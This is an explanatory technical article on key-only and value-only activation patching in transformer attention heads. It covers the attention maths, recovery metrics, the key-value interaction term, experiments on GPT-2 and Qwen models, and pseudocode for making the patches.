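# Key-only and value-only activation patching in transformer attention heads

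## How an attention head works and what patching measures

Key-only and value-only activation patching are experimental methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes by studying its parts. Both apply to attention heads, small components of the transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models. A head moves information from some positions in a text to others. Its keys help determine which positions it reads, and its values determine what it takes from them. In either method, an experimenter runs the model on one prompt, replaces the head's keys (or values) with those the model computed on a different prompt, and sees how the answer changes.

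### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network, or MLP. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The MLP processes each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions.

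Neither part overwrites what came before. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the state at position $i$ after layer $l$ as a sum:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ is what the attention heads add and $m$ is what the MLP adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The stream itself does no computation. Each component reads from it through a linear map and adds its result back, and everything one layer passes to a later one goes through the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities for the next token.

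### One head, step by step

Take a head that is computing its output at position $i$, the reading position. In a model that writes text from left to right, it can draw on position $i$ and on every earlier one. These are the attended positions, $j$. The recipe comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Write $x$ for the residual stream as it enters the layer, leaving aside a normalisation step. Three learned matrices project it into queries, keys and values:

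$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

These vectors are much shorter than the residual stream: 64 numbers against 512 in the original model. The head then scores each attended position by the dot product of its key with the query, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are non-negative and sum to one:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

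The divisor is $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so longer keys tend to give scores of larger magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would make the softmax's gradients almost vanish and stall training. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings the variance back to 1.

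Finally the head averages the values with those weights, and an output matrix maps the result back to the width of the residual stream:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad o_i = W_O r_i$$

If a head attends to two positions with scores of 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If their values are single numbers, 10 and 0, the weighted average is about 8.8. Because the weights sum to 1, raising the second score to 2 lowers the first position's weight to 0.5, although nothing about the first position has changed.

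Vaswani and colleagues describe the outputs of a layer's heads as being concatenated and multiplied by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own block of that matrix and adding the results. The heads in a layer are therefore independent, so an experimenter can edit one without changing the others.

### The query-key circuit and the output-value circuit

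Substituting the projections into the equations gives a score of $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j / \sqrt{d_k}$ and an output of $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$. The query and key matrices act only as a product, and so do the output and value matrices. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the query-key circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the second the output-value circuit, which determines what the head writes if it attends to a given position.

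"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to justify analyzing a head's attention weights separately from the information it moves. The model runs once to record every head's attention weights, then runs again with those weights frozen at the recorded values. If the model has only attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinearity came from computing the attention weights.

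The split between the query-key and output-value circuits predicts a type of error. Suppose one head reads from "keep" and raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The query-key circuit depends only on "keep" and "in" (or "at"), and the output-value circuit depends only on "keep" and the next word. Because neither circuit depends on all three words, the head must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues report that they often found such errors in their one-layer models.

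The first of the two circuits is easier to inspect. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), a preprint on building more readable transformers, notes that anyone can plot a head's attention weights, whereas a value is a dense vector whose coordinates need not correspond to anything a person could name. But a plot of the weights shows only where the head attended. Testing whether the model's answer depended on that attention requires a causal intervention.

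Carrying the split over to such experiments is complicated because Elhage and colleagues separated only the weights, in models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The key and the value at an attended position are both projections of the same $x_j$, so whatever an earlier layer writes there can change both at once.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the idea to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They took it from mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for estimating how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Their treatment was changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", and their intermediate variables were single neurons and attention heads.

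Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the procedure with two sentences about landmarks. It takes three passes:

1. The donor run. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris", and the experimenter stores its activations.
2. The unpatched recipient run. The model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter records its output, which should favour "Rome".
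3. The patched recipient run. The model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its stored counterpart from the donor run.

If the third pass moves towards "Paris", the activation carried something that helps to tell the two landmarks apart.

When that activation is a head's whole result, the intervention is called an output patch. In current practice, as *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes it, the experimenter overwrites the head's weighted average of values, $r_i$, at one position, just before the output projection. This avoids a complication in the many newer models whose heads share keys and values. The experimenter doesn't edit the other heads or the MLPs, but the altered residual stream can still change the outputs of those in later layers, so the measured effect includes these changes.

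*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that patching traces only the differences between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines which components it can find. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre picks out components that deal with the landmark, while swapping the English sentence for its Italian translation picks out components that deal with the language and may not change how the model recalls the fact. A head that does the same thing on both prompts will show no effect, even if the model relies on it heavily.

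### The logit difference and recovery

"Moves towards Paris" needs a number. The usual choice is the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other:

$$LD = \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome})$$

The logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured it in GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences about two people, one of whom gives the other something. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the mean logit difference was 3.56 in favour of the right name, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

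Recovery puts the result on a common scale. It is the share of the difference between the two unpatched runs that the patch reproduces:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}{LD_{\text{donor}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}$$

Suppose the donor run gives +5, the recipient run −3, and the patched run +1. Recovery is then 4/8, or 50%. A recovery of 0% means the patch did nothing, and 100% means it brought the output to the donor's value. A negative value means the patch moved the output away from the donor's. Some papers, such as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), compute the same ratio from probabilities.

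Probability can miss heads that work against the right answer, because it cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two such heads in the Mary-and-John task, and Zhang and Nanda found that the logit difference detected both but probability detected only one. The right name's probability averaged only 0.03 in their recipient runs, so a harmful head could barely lower it. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that simply breaks the model flattens its predictions. This lowers the recipient's favoured answer, which looks like a shift towards the donor's. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

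### Restoring a damaged run and disturbing an intact one

Patching can go in two directions. In a restoring experiment the recipient run lacks the behaviour of interest and the donor run has it, and the experimenter looks for activations that are sufficient to bring it back. In a disturbing experiment the recipient run is intact and the donor activations come from a prompt without the behaviour. A drop in performance then marks an activation as necessary. (The literature calls these denoising and noising.)

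Disturbing and restoring activations can identify different parts of the same circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Disturbing either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so disturbing finds both. Restoring only the head does nothing if "Peace" is still missing, while restoring only the neuron recovers the completion because its stored activation already includes the head's effect. Restoring works better when parts are redundant. If either of two heads is sufficient, disturbing one has no effect, but restoring one recovers the behavior.

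Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over when the usual ones stop working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. *HydraHead* (2026) replaces a head's intact output with its output from a corrupted run and treats a negligible drop as a sign that the head is dispensable. This inference calls for caution, because the head may be doing the work in the intact run, with another head taking over only when it is patched.

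Patching results also depend on how the recipient run is corrupted. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, then restored one internal state at a time. Zhang and Nanda compared such noise with replacing the name by another of the same length. In uncorrupted runs of the Mary-and-John task, the heads that copy the answer put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the correct name. Swapping a name kept this pattern but exchanged the roles of the two names, while noise made the pattern less distinct, with weights of 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Because noise itself disrupts attention, it is a poor choice for studying where a head attends, and Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens whenever the prompts allow it.

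### What an output patch leaves open

Output patches rank heads well. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patched each head of GPT-2 small in turn at the last token of the Mary-and-John task, and the three heads with the highest recovery were the three that Wang and colleagues had identified as copying the name. The search took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

But a ranking doesn't explain why a head matters. The toy head has weights of 0.88 and 0.12 on values of 10 and 0, so its output is 8.8. Swapping the two scores lowers the output to 1.2 because most of the weight moves to the other position. Swapping the values instead also gives 1.2, since the weights stay the same but the position with most of the weight now has a value of 0. An output patch copies only the 1.2, so it can't show whether the scores or the values changed.

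Wang and colleagues knew that other components can influence a head through its queries, keys or values. For the name-copying heads, they tested only the queries. They set the keys and values aside without testing them, arguing that the values appeared to be plain copies and that the keys came too early in the sentence to hold much information about the task. Patching the queries, keys and values separately makes it possible to test all three.

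*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) patches queries, keys and values separately in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. Each image is a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and the question asks for the letter inside a given shape, such as the star. Donor and recipient runs differ in both image and question. Patching the outputs of 16 heads at the word that names the shape made the model pick the panel that was correct in the donor run in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for the same number of random heads from the same layers. The separate patches begin to show why these heads matter. With donor queries in the eight strongest query heads, the model answered the donor's question about the recipient's image in 81.0% of cases. With donor keys for the image in the eight strongest key heads, the model still answered the recipient's question,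 but in 83.1% of cases it picked the panel where that shape sat in the donor's image. Donor values for the image, read by the original heads, left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases.

These numbers come from one preprint that has not yet been replicated, and the three sets of heads overlap but are not identical. The null result for the values also depends on the prompts. According to Gandikota and colleagues, the result was null because the values these heads read carried only a panel's location, and the locations were the same in both images.

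## What replacing only the keys or only the values does to a head's output

Donor keys and donor values can have very different effects on the same head, and the reason lies in the weighted average that the head computes. Take one head at one reading position. Let $p_j$ be the attention weight on attended position $j$, let $v_j$ be the value there, and let $y$ be the head's output before it reaches the output matrix:

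$$y = \sum_j p_j v_j$$

### Two patches and their interaction

A prime marks a quantity that changes when we patch in donor activations. The donor's values are $v'_j$, and $p'_j$ are the attention weights the head computes from the recipient's query and the donor's keys. These weights may differ from those in the donor run, where the query may be different.

A key-only patch turns the output into $\sum_j p'_j v_j$, and a value-only patch turns it into $\sum_j p_j v'_j$. Subtracting the original output gives the effect of each:

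$$\Delta_K = \sum_j (p'_j - p_j)\,v_j, \qquad \Delta_V = \sum_j p_j\,(v'_j - v_j)$$

A joint patch uses the donor's keys and values together, and the output becomes $\sum_j p'_j v'_j$. To compare it with the separate patches, write each new quantity as the old one plus a change, and multiply out:

$$\sum_j p'_j v'_j = \sum_j \big[p_j + (p'_j - p_j)\big]\big[v_j + (v'_j - v_j)\big]$$

One of the four resulting sums is the original output $y$. Two are $\Delta_K$ and $\Delta_V$. The last is new:

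$$\Delta_{KV} = \Delta_K + \Delta_V + I, \qquad I = \sum_j (p'_j - p_j)(v'_j - v_j)$$

$I$ is the interaction term, the joint effect minus the sum of the two separate effects. *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives* (Huang, Chlon and colleagues, 2026) derives the same decomposition for edits of any size, as long as the query stays fixed. The output matrix is linear, so the decomposition still holds after the model applies that matrix and after it sums the heads in a layer.

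Attention weights sum to one before and after the patch, so the changes $p'_j - p_j$ sum to zero. A key-only patch therefore has no effect on a head's output if the head's values are the same at every position. For the same reason, the interaction is zero if the donor's values differ from the recipient's by the same vector at every position. It is also zero if either the weights or the values are unchanged.

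An experimenter can measure the interaction without looking inside the head. It takes four runs: one unpatched, one with donor keys, one with donor values and one with both. Writing $y_0$, $y_K$, $y_V$ and $y_{KV}$ for their outputs,

$$I = y_{KV} - y_K - y_V + y_0$$

The same formula works with the logit difference in place of the head's output, though the result then includes any interaction that later layers add.

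### Two records that swap places

Suppose the recipient prompt reads "Ann: yes. Bob: no." and the donor prompt reads "Bob: no. Ann: yes." Both end with a question about Ann. A head at the end of the prompt attends mainly to Ann's record and copies her answer. Let the head's value for each record be a single number, 2 for "yes" and −2 for "no", and let the head put 0.9 of its attention on Ann's record and 0.1 on Bob's.

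In the recipient run the weights are (0.9, 0.1) and the values are (2, −2), so the output is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. The donor's keys reverse the weights to (0.1, 0.9), and the donor's values are (−2, 2). The four runs give:

| | Recipient's values (2, −2) | Donor's values (−2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's keys, weights (0.9, 0.1) | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| Donor's keys, weights (0.1, 0.9) | −1.6 | 1.6 |

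With donor keys alone, the head attends to the second record, which holds Bob's "no" in the recipient prompt. With donor values alone, it still attends to the first record, which now holds Bob's "no". Each patch alone lowers the output by 3.2, from 1.6 to −1.6. With both patches, the head attends to the second record, which now holds Ann's "yes", so the output is 1.6, the same as without patching. The separate effects add up to −6.4 and the joint effect is 0, so the interaction is 6.4.

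This head's effect can't be meaningfully divided between its keys and its values, because the total effect of patching both is zero. Recovery is undefined here, since it divides by the difference between the two unpatched runs, which is also zero. If the patches are added one at a time, the effect of each depends on the order. Whichever goes first lowers the output by 3.2, and the other then raises it by 3.2. Averaging over the two orders gives keys and values an effect of zero each, even though patching either one alone makes the head give the wrong answer.

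The same difficulty arises when the total isn't zero. Suppose the donor prompt has "no" for both people, so its values are (−2, −2). The joint patch lowers the output by 3.6, the key-only patch by 3.2, and the value-only patch by 3.6. By this measure, the keys would account for 89% of the effect and the values for 100%. The two effects overlap because either patch alone is enough to make the head output a "no".

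The key-only and value-only patches can also each have little or no effect when patching both together has a large one. Suppose the recipient prompt is "Ann: yes. Bob: yes." and the donor prompt is "Bob: yes. Ann: no." Patching in the donor keys changes nothing, because the recipient's two values are equal. Patching in the donor values lowers the output by only 0.4, because the changed record has a weight of 0.1. Patching in both lowers it by 3.6. An experimenter who ran only the separate patches would conclude that this head contributed little to the answer.

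Reversing the direction of the experiment also shows that the effect of replacing the keys depends on the values. In the example with the swapped records, giving the donor run the recipient's keys lowers its output by 3.2, from 1.6 to −1.6. If key and value effects simply added, this would undo the key effect and raise the output by 3.2.

Patching a whole head can also produce an interaction. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the interaction between each attention head of GPT-2 small and the rest of the model on the Mary-and-John task. Restoring one name-copying head's output in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, but replacing the same head's output in an intact run lowered it by only 0.294. The interaction is the second effect minus the first, or −2.281. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that this kind of interaction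 disappears if the later layers respond linearly over the range of activations involved. The interaction between keys and values remains even then, because the head itself multiplies attention weights by values. An effect measured at the logits may therefore include two interactions, one inside the head and one in the layers after it.

### Why the value patch is linear and the key patch is not

In a value-only patch, the weights $p_j$ are constant, so the output is a fixed weighted sum of the values. Moving every value a quarter of the way towards the donor's produces exactly a quarter of the full effect. Effects at different positions also add. In the example with the swapped records, replacing only the first value changes the output by −3.6 and replacing only the second changes it by +0.4. Together these equal the full value patch's effect of −3.2.

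Linearity also means that each value's contribution scales with its attention weight, so even a completely different value makes almost no difference at a position the head hardly attends to. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a preprint on writing new behaviour into transformers, reports this limit in edits made through attention. The reading position received an average over several positions, which diluted the edited value. Edits to the quietest part of a layer's attention took hold and stayed local in 1% of trials. Choosing the head that attended most sharply to the relevant position raised the amount that arrived from 0.30 to 1.53, but raised the success rate only to 8%. The edits that worked changed the query and key along with the value.

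A key affects the output by a longer route. The score is linear in the key, but the softmax that turns the scores into weights is not. If a patch changes the key at only one position, and thereby changes its score by $d$, the new weight there is

$$p'_j = \frac{p_j e^{d}}{1 - p_j + p_j e^{d}}$$

The attention weight on position $j$ is an S-shaped function of the score change $d$, as *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out. Raising a score by 2 takes a weight of 0.5 to 0.88 but a weight of 0.99 only to 0.999, so the effect of patching a key depends heavily on how concentrated the head's attention already is. The other positions lose the weight that position $j$ gains, in proportion to the weights they had. The output therefore changes by the gain in weight times the difference between $v_j$ and the weighted average of the other values. If $v_j is close to that average, a patched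 key can attract a lot of attention and barely change the output.

The two records show how far from linear the effect of patching the keys is. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to scores that differ by about 2.2, and the donor's keys reverse the sign of that difference. Moving the keys a quarter of the way reduces the difference to 1.1, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and lowers the output by 0.6. A quarter of the full effect would be 0.8, which is the drop from the quarter-strength value patch. Estimating the full effect from the slope at the starting point is even less accurate, since multiplying that slope by the full change in the scores gives a drop of about 1.6, half the real one.

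The effects of key patches at different positions don't add, because all the positions share one softmax denominator. For example, a head might put nearly all its attention on one position whose value is 1, while two others have low scores and values of 0. If a donor key raises the second position's score to match the first, the output falls from about 1 to about 1/2. Patching only the third position's key in the same way has the same effect. Patching both keys lowers the output to about 1/3, a drop of about 2/3, while the two separate drops sum to about 1.

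This matters because researchers often estimate patch effects from gradients, which takes far fewer runs than making every patch. Kramár and colleagues therefore handle keys and queries separately. They recompute the attention weights exactly after each hypothetical key or query change, and use a linear approximation only for the downstream effects.

Huang and colleagues measured the error of a linear estimate for key-only edits in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba. Like many current models, it uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes a token's position by rotating its key and query through angles that depend on the position. They rotated stored keys as though the tokens were 16 or 128 positions away, left the query and values unchanged, and ran the rest of the model. On a task where the model had to work out which of two labels belonged to which category,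 the edits changed the logit difference by 0.057 on average. An exact calculation of the head's output, combined with a linear estimate of the later layers, was off by 0.028. When they also linearised the rotation and the softmax, the error rose to 0.160, almost three times the error of predicting no change. Some of that error comes from linearising the rotation, so the figure overstates the softmax's contribution.

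The same study also measured an effect specific to the softmax. The rotation acts on many pairs of key coordinates, turning some fast and others slowly. Huang and colleagues rotated the fast pairs and the middle pairs separately, then together. The separate changes in the scores add up exactly to the combined change, but the changes in the heads' outputs did not. The mismatch in the outputs was 3% to 9% of the combined change for a shift of 16 positions and 16% to 27% for a shift of 128.

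### How the key-only patch differs from query, weight and output patches

Researchers can replace other parts of a head's computation as well. Write $p(q,k)$ for the attention weights that a query and a set of keys produce, with primes for donor activations. The possible patches then differ only in where the primes go:

| Patch | Head's output | What comes from the donor run |
|---|---|---|
| Query | $\sum_j p_j(q',k)\,v_j$ | The query that the head compares with each key |
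| Key-only | $\sum_j p_j(q,k')\,v_j$ | How well each position matches the recipient's query |
| Weight | $\sum_j p_j(q',k')\,v_j$ | The finished attention weights |
| Value-only | $\sum_j p_j(q,k)\,v'_j$ | What the head collects at each position |
| Joint key and value | $\sum_j p_j(q,k')\,v'_j$ | Everything at the attended positions |
| Output | $\sum_j p_j(q',k')\,v'_j$ | The whole result |

A key-only patch changes the content that the head passes to later layers, because the head now reads different values. In the example with the swapped records, it turned a "yes" into a "no" but left every value unchanged. Keys are often summarised as "where" and values as "what", which is a fair description of what the experimenter replaces but is misleading about what the later layers receive.

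After a key-only patch, the head's output is still an average of the recipient's values. The patch can therefore produce Bob's answer in place of Ann's, but not an answer absent from those values. A value-only patch can bring in outside content, but only at positions that the recipient's attention weights already cover.

Query and key patches both act through the attention weights, and their formulas look alike for a single head at a single reading position. But a query affects the head's output only at its own position, while a key is used in the scores at its own position and every later one, so patching it can change the output in many places. Kramár and colleagues estimate a key's effect by adding up the changes in attention weight over all the queries that can attend to it, whereas a query's effect involves only its own row of weights. An experimenter who cares about a single reading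 position has to use the patched key only when computing the scores at that position. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), which studies a transformer that produces two-digit answers, restricts a joint patch of keys and values in this way. The donor keys and values for one input digit are visible only from the positions that produce the answer, which keep the recipient's queries. All other positions use the original keys and values.

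Query and key patches can also carry different information. In the vision-language model that Gandikota and colleagues studied, the queries carried the request for a shape and the keys carried the layout of the panels. When they patched both in the same heads, the model selected the panel that was correct in the donor run in 95.0% of cases. One would expect roughly this from the algebra, because the correct panel's location depends on the match between the request and the layout.

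A weight patch gives this combined result in one step but does not show whether the query or the keys produced it. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), which studies how persuasive text changes a model's choice from a list of options, uses weight patches in two experiments. Both start from a patch in an earlier layer that replaces the attention output at the tokens of the option list. In the replay experiment, the researchers record the attention weights that this earlier patch produces in certain later heads and copy only those weights into an otherwise untouched run. In the freezing experiment, they leave the earlier patch in place and hold the later heads' weights at their original values. In these tests, the weights of the heads that the study calls decision heads accounted for a substantial portion of the effect, and the weights of a set of auxiliary heads generally accounted for less. Changed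 keys at the option tokens are the most likely cause, because the earlier patch was applied there. But that patch could also have altered the query at the final token through the layers in between, and replacing finished weights cannot rule this out.

Replacing the entire residual stream at a position changes both the keys and the values computed from it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that freezing the attention weights separates every path that runs through them from the paths that run through the values. For a head that reads the patched position directly, the effect that remains after freezing is the value-only effect, $\sum_j p_j(v'_j - v_j)$. Subtracting this from the unfrozen effect leaves the key effect and the interaction, plus a query effect if the query has changed.

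An output patch includes all of these changes. When the query is the same in both runs, the output patch is identical to the joint patch at that reading position. In the example with the swapped records, patching the head's output would replace 1.6 with 1.6, so a search by output patching would miss a head that the answer depends on. A large gap between the summed effects of the separate patches and the effect of the output patch points to an interaction or a changed query.

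### A test of the interaction term in two Qwen models

In a September 2026 preprint, Huang and colleagues tested whether the interaction is only a small correction in real models. They made 5,120 edits and continued running the model from each patched state. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct at layer 18 and the 1.5-billion-parameter version at layers 14 and 21, counting layers from zero.

Huang and colleagues tested each model on two tasks. In the retrieval task, the prompt lists eight records such as "Entity 06: B" and the model must give the label of one entity. The donor prompt moves the entity numbers to other records and flips every label. In the sentiment task, the prompt gives eight labelled film reviews and the model must label a ninth. The donor prompt flips the eight labels but leaves the reviews unchanged. Using 32 prompt pairs per task, they replaced the keys, the values or both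 for one record or labelled review at a time with those from the donor. They did this in all heads of the chosen layer and kept the recipient's query. This gave 4,608 edits across the six combinations of model, layer and task. The other 512 edits replaced keys and values together at partial strength.

In the retrieval prompts, key and value patches could interact, for example when the patched record is the one the question asks about. Patching in only the donor's values puts the opposite label where a lookup head is reading. Patching in the donor's keys as well makes the record belong to a different entity, so the head should give it less weight and the flipped label should matter less.

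For every joint patch, Huang and colleagues predicted the change in the logit difference between answers A and B. They calculated the change in the heads' output exactly and multiplied it by a gradient from the unpatched run, which describes how the logit difference responds to small changes in the layer's attention output. One version of the prediction added the separate key and value effects, $\Delta_K + \Delta_V$. Another also included $I$. The table gives the average size of the real effect and the average error of each prediction, all in logits:

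| Model, layer and task | Real effect | Error without interaction | Error with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, layer 18, retrieval | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 0.000004 |
| 0.5B, layer 18, sentiment | 0.0079 | 0.0031 | 0.00003 |
| 1.5B, layer 14, retrieval | 0.0083 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 1.5B, layer 14, sentiment | 0.0123 | 0.0032 | 0.0003 |
| 1.5B, layer 21, retrieval | 0.0990 | 0.1079 | 0.0078 |
| 1.5B, layer 21, sentiment | 0.1085 | 0.1096 | 0.0045 |

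Keeping the interaction cut the error more than ninefold in every setting. In the layer-21 retrieval setting, the error fell from 0.1079 to 0.0078. Adding only the separate effects gave a larger error there than predicting that the patch would do nothing (0.0990). The interaction that Huang and colleagues measured from the four runs averaged 0.116 in size, more than the joint effect. The separate effects and the interaction must therefore sometimes have opposed each other, as in the swapped-records example, where they cancel completely.

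In the same setting, most of the error in a simple estimate came from leaving out the interaction rather than from linearising the softmax. An estimate that did both had an error of 0.1128. Calculating the softmax exactly reduced this by only 4%, to 0.1079, and adding the interaction then removed 93% of the remaining error. In an earlier run at this layer, with slightly different prompts, the separate effects were not hard to predict, with errors of 0.0058 for key-only patches and 0.0024 for value-only patches. For joint patches, the error was 0.0815 without the interaction and 0.0041 with it.

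Whether the interaction matters depends on the size of the edit. If a patch moves keys and values a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the donor's, the separate effects start out proportional to $\alpha$ and the interaction to $\alpha^2$:

$$I(\alpha) \approx \alpha^2 \sum_j p_j\,(d_j - \bar d)\,(v'_j - v_j)$$

Here $d_j$ is the change in the score at position $j$ under the full patch, and $\bar d$ is the average of these changes under the original attention weights. The interaction is large when the scores and the values change together. In the layer-21 retrieval setting, at a tenth of full strength, this approximation had an error of 0.00024, close to the exact term's 0.00017. At full strength, the approximation's error was 0.088 and the exact term's was 0.0078. Ordinary patching replaces keys and values completely, so the small-edit approximation is of little use there.

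The decomposition is exact only for the head's output. The effect on the answer is still a prediction, because the gradient treats every later layer as linear. Even with the interaction included, the prediction error in the layer-21 retrieval setting grew from 0.00017 at a tenth of full strength to 0.0023 at half strength and 0.0078 at full strength. The error stayed small compared with the real effects for these models and prompts, but the algebra does not guarantee that it will for others.

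The effects were also small. Replacing one record at layer 21 changed the logit difference by about 0.1, which shifts the odds between the two answers by roughly 10%. In the other four settings, the change was about 0.01 or less, and the smallest errors approach the precision of the arithmetic. The 0.5-billion-parameter model answered only 47% of the retrieval questions correctly when choosing between two labels, so its results provide little evidence about how a model looks up a record. All the evidence comes from one preprint on two small models of the same family, and other groups have not yet replicated it.

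## Making the replacement in a real model

To make either patch, an experimenter pauses the model inside one attention layer, replaces some of a head's keys or values, and lets the run continue. The replacement takes only a few lines of code, but choosing where to make it is harder, because a model transforms each key several times before using it and, in many current models, several heads share the same keys and values.

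### Aligning the prompts

A patch needs a donor token for every recipient token it changes. The simplest way to get one is to write two prompts with the same number of tokens, so that each position plays the same role in both. Gandikota and colleagues asked only about shapes with one-token names, so their donor and recipient prompts had the same length and the text differed only at the name of the shape. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* builds its prompts from random words, keeping only those that form a single token and don't merge with the separator between them, and checks the length of every prompt before use.

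Small differences in the text can break the alignment. The strings "hello", " hello" and "Hello" are three different tokens. Many models also expect a special token at the start of the prompt, which shifts every other token by one position. TransformerLens, a Python library used in much of this work, adds this token by default, even for models trained without one. Its reference page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* warns that off-by-one position errors usually come from this token.

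### The two patches, step by step

With the prompts aligned, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a layer and a head, the attended positions $S$ whose keys or values will change, and the reading positions $T$ where the change will take effect.
2. Run the donor prompt and store the head's keys and values.
3. Run the recipient prompt up to the chosen layer and compute the head's queries, keys and values as usual.
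4. Make the replacement and compute the head's new output at each reading position.
5. Run the rest of the model normally and measure the answer.

Only step 4 differs between the two patches. For a key-only patch it is:

```
for i in T:
    for every j <= i:
        if j in S:  score[j] = Q[i] · K_donor[j] / sqrt(d_k)
        else:       score[j] = Q[i] · K[j] / sqrt(d_k)
    A = softmax(score)
    r[i] = sum over j of A[j] * V[j]
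```

For a value-only patch it is:

```
for i in T:
    for every j <= i:
        score[j] = Q[i] · K[j] / sqrt(d_k)
    A = softmax(score)
    r[i] = sum over j of A[j] * (V_donor[j] if j in S else V[j])
```

In both blocks, `r[i]` is the head's weighted average before the output matrix. A joint patch takes the scores from the first block and the last line from the second.

The key-only patch requires recomputing the softmax over the whole row, even if $S$ contains a single position. Gandikota and colleagues replaced only the keys of image tokens and left the scores of the text tokens unchanged. The attention weights on the text could still change, because all the weights in a row sum to 1. The value-only patch needs no new softmax, so Gandikota and colleagues add the value effect $\Delta_V$, summed over the positions in $S$, to the head's existing output.

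Patching heads in several layers at once needs more care. A patch in layer 15 alters the residual stream at the reading position, so a head in layer 18 may compute a different query there than it would in the unpatched recipient run. To keep the original query, an experimenter has to record it in the unpatched run and write it back during the patched run. Gandikota and colleagues use this method whenever they need to hold part of the model fixed.

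Many models compute attention with fused routines, which return the head's output without storing the table of attention weights. Gandikota and colleagues used a slower "eager" implementation, which let them read and change every intermediate state. They saved time by reusing the start of each run. In a left-to-right model, a change at a late position can't affect earlier ones, so they stored the keys and values of everything up to the end of the image and reran only the text after it. In their single-answer prompts, this meant recomputing 22 tokens instead of 602.

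### One reading position or every later one

The set $T$ strongly affects what the patch measures. In a 20-token prompt, overwriting the key at position 5 can change the head's output at 16 positions, and heads in later layers can carry those changes to the final token. The measured effect combines this indirect influence with the new key's direct effect on the final token's attention. Overwriting a value also mixes direct and indirect effects.

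$T$ should contain only the final token when the aim is to test how a head selects what to read there. Changing a key for every later reading position is the better test of whether the model relies on that key at all. If a paper says only that it "patched the keys", readers can't tell which of these experiments was run.

Restricting the reading positions takes more code, because the model normally holds only one copy of each key. The experimenter must use the donor's copy for the chosen rows and the recipient's for the rest. A full overwrite is easier and also works with fused attention routines, because it happens before the routine starts.

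### The input, the projected key and the rotated key

Section by section, a key passes through a short pipeline. The model normalises the residual stream, multiplies it by the key matrix, in some models normalises the result again, and finally rotates it to encode the token's position. An experimenter can make the replacement at any of these stages:

| What the experimenter replaces | What the recipient run still computes | Position encoded in the key |
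|---|---|---|
| Input to the key projection | Projection, key normalisation, rotation | Recipient's |
| Projected key | Key normalisation, rotation | Recipient's |
| Normalised key | Rotation | Recipient's |
| Rotated key | Scores only | Donor's |

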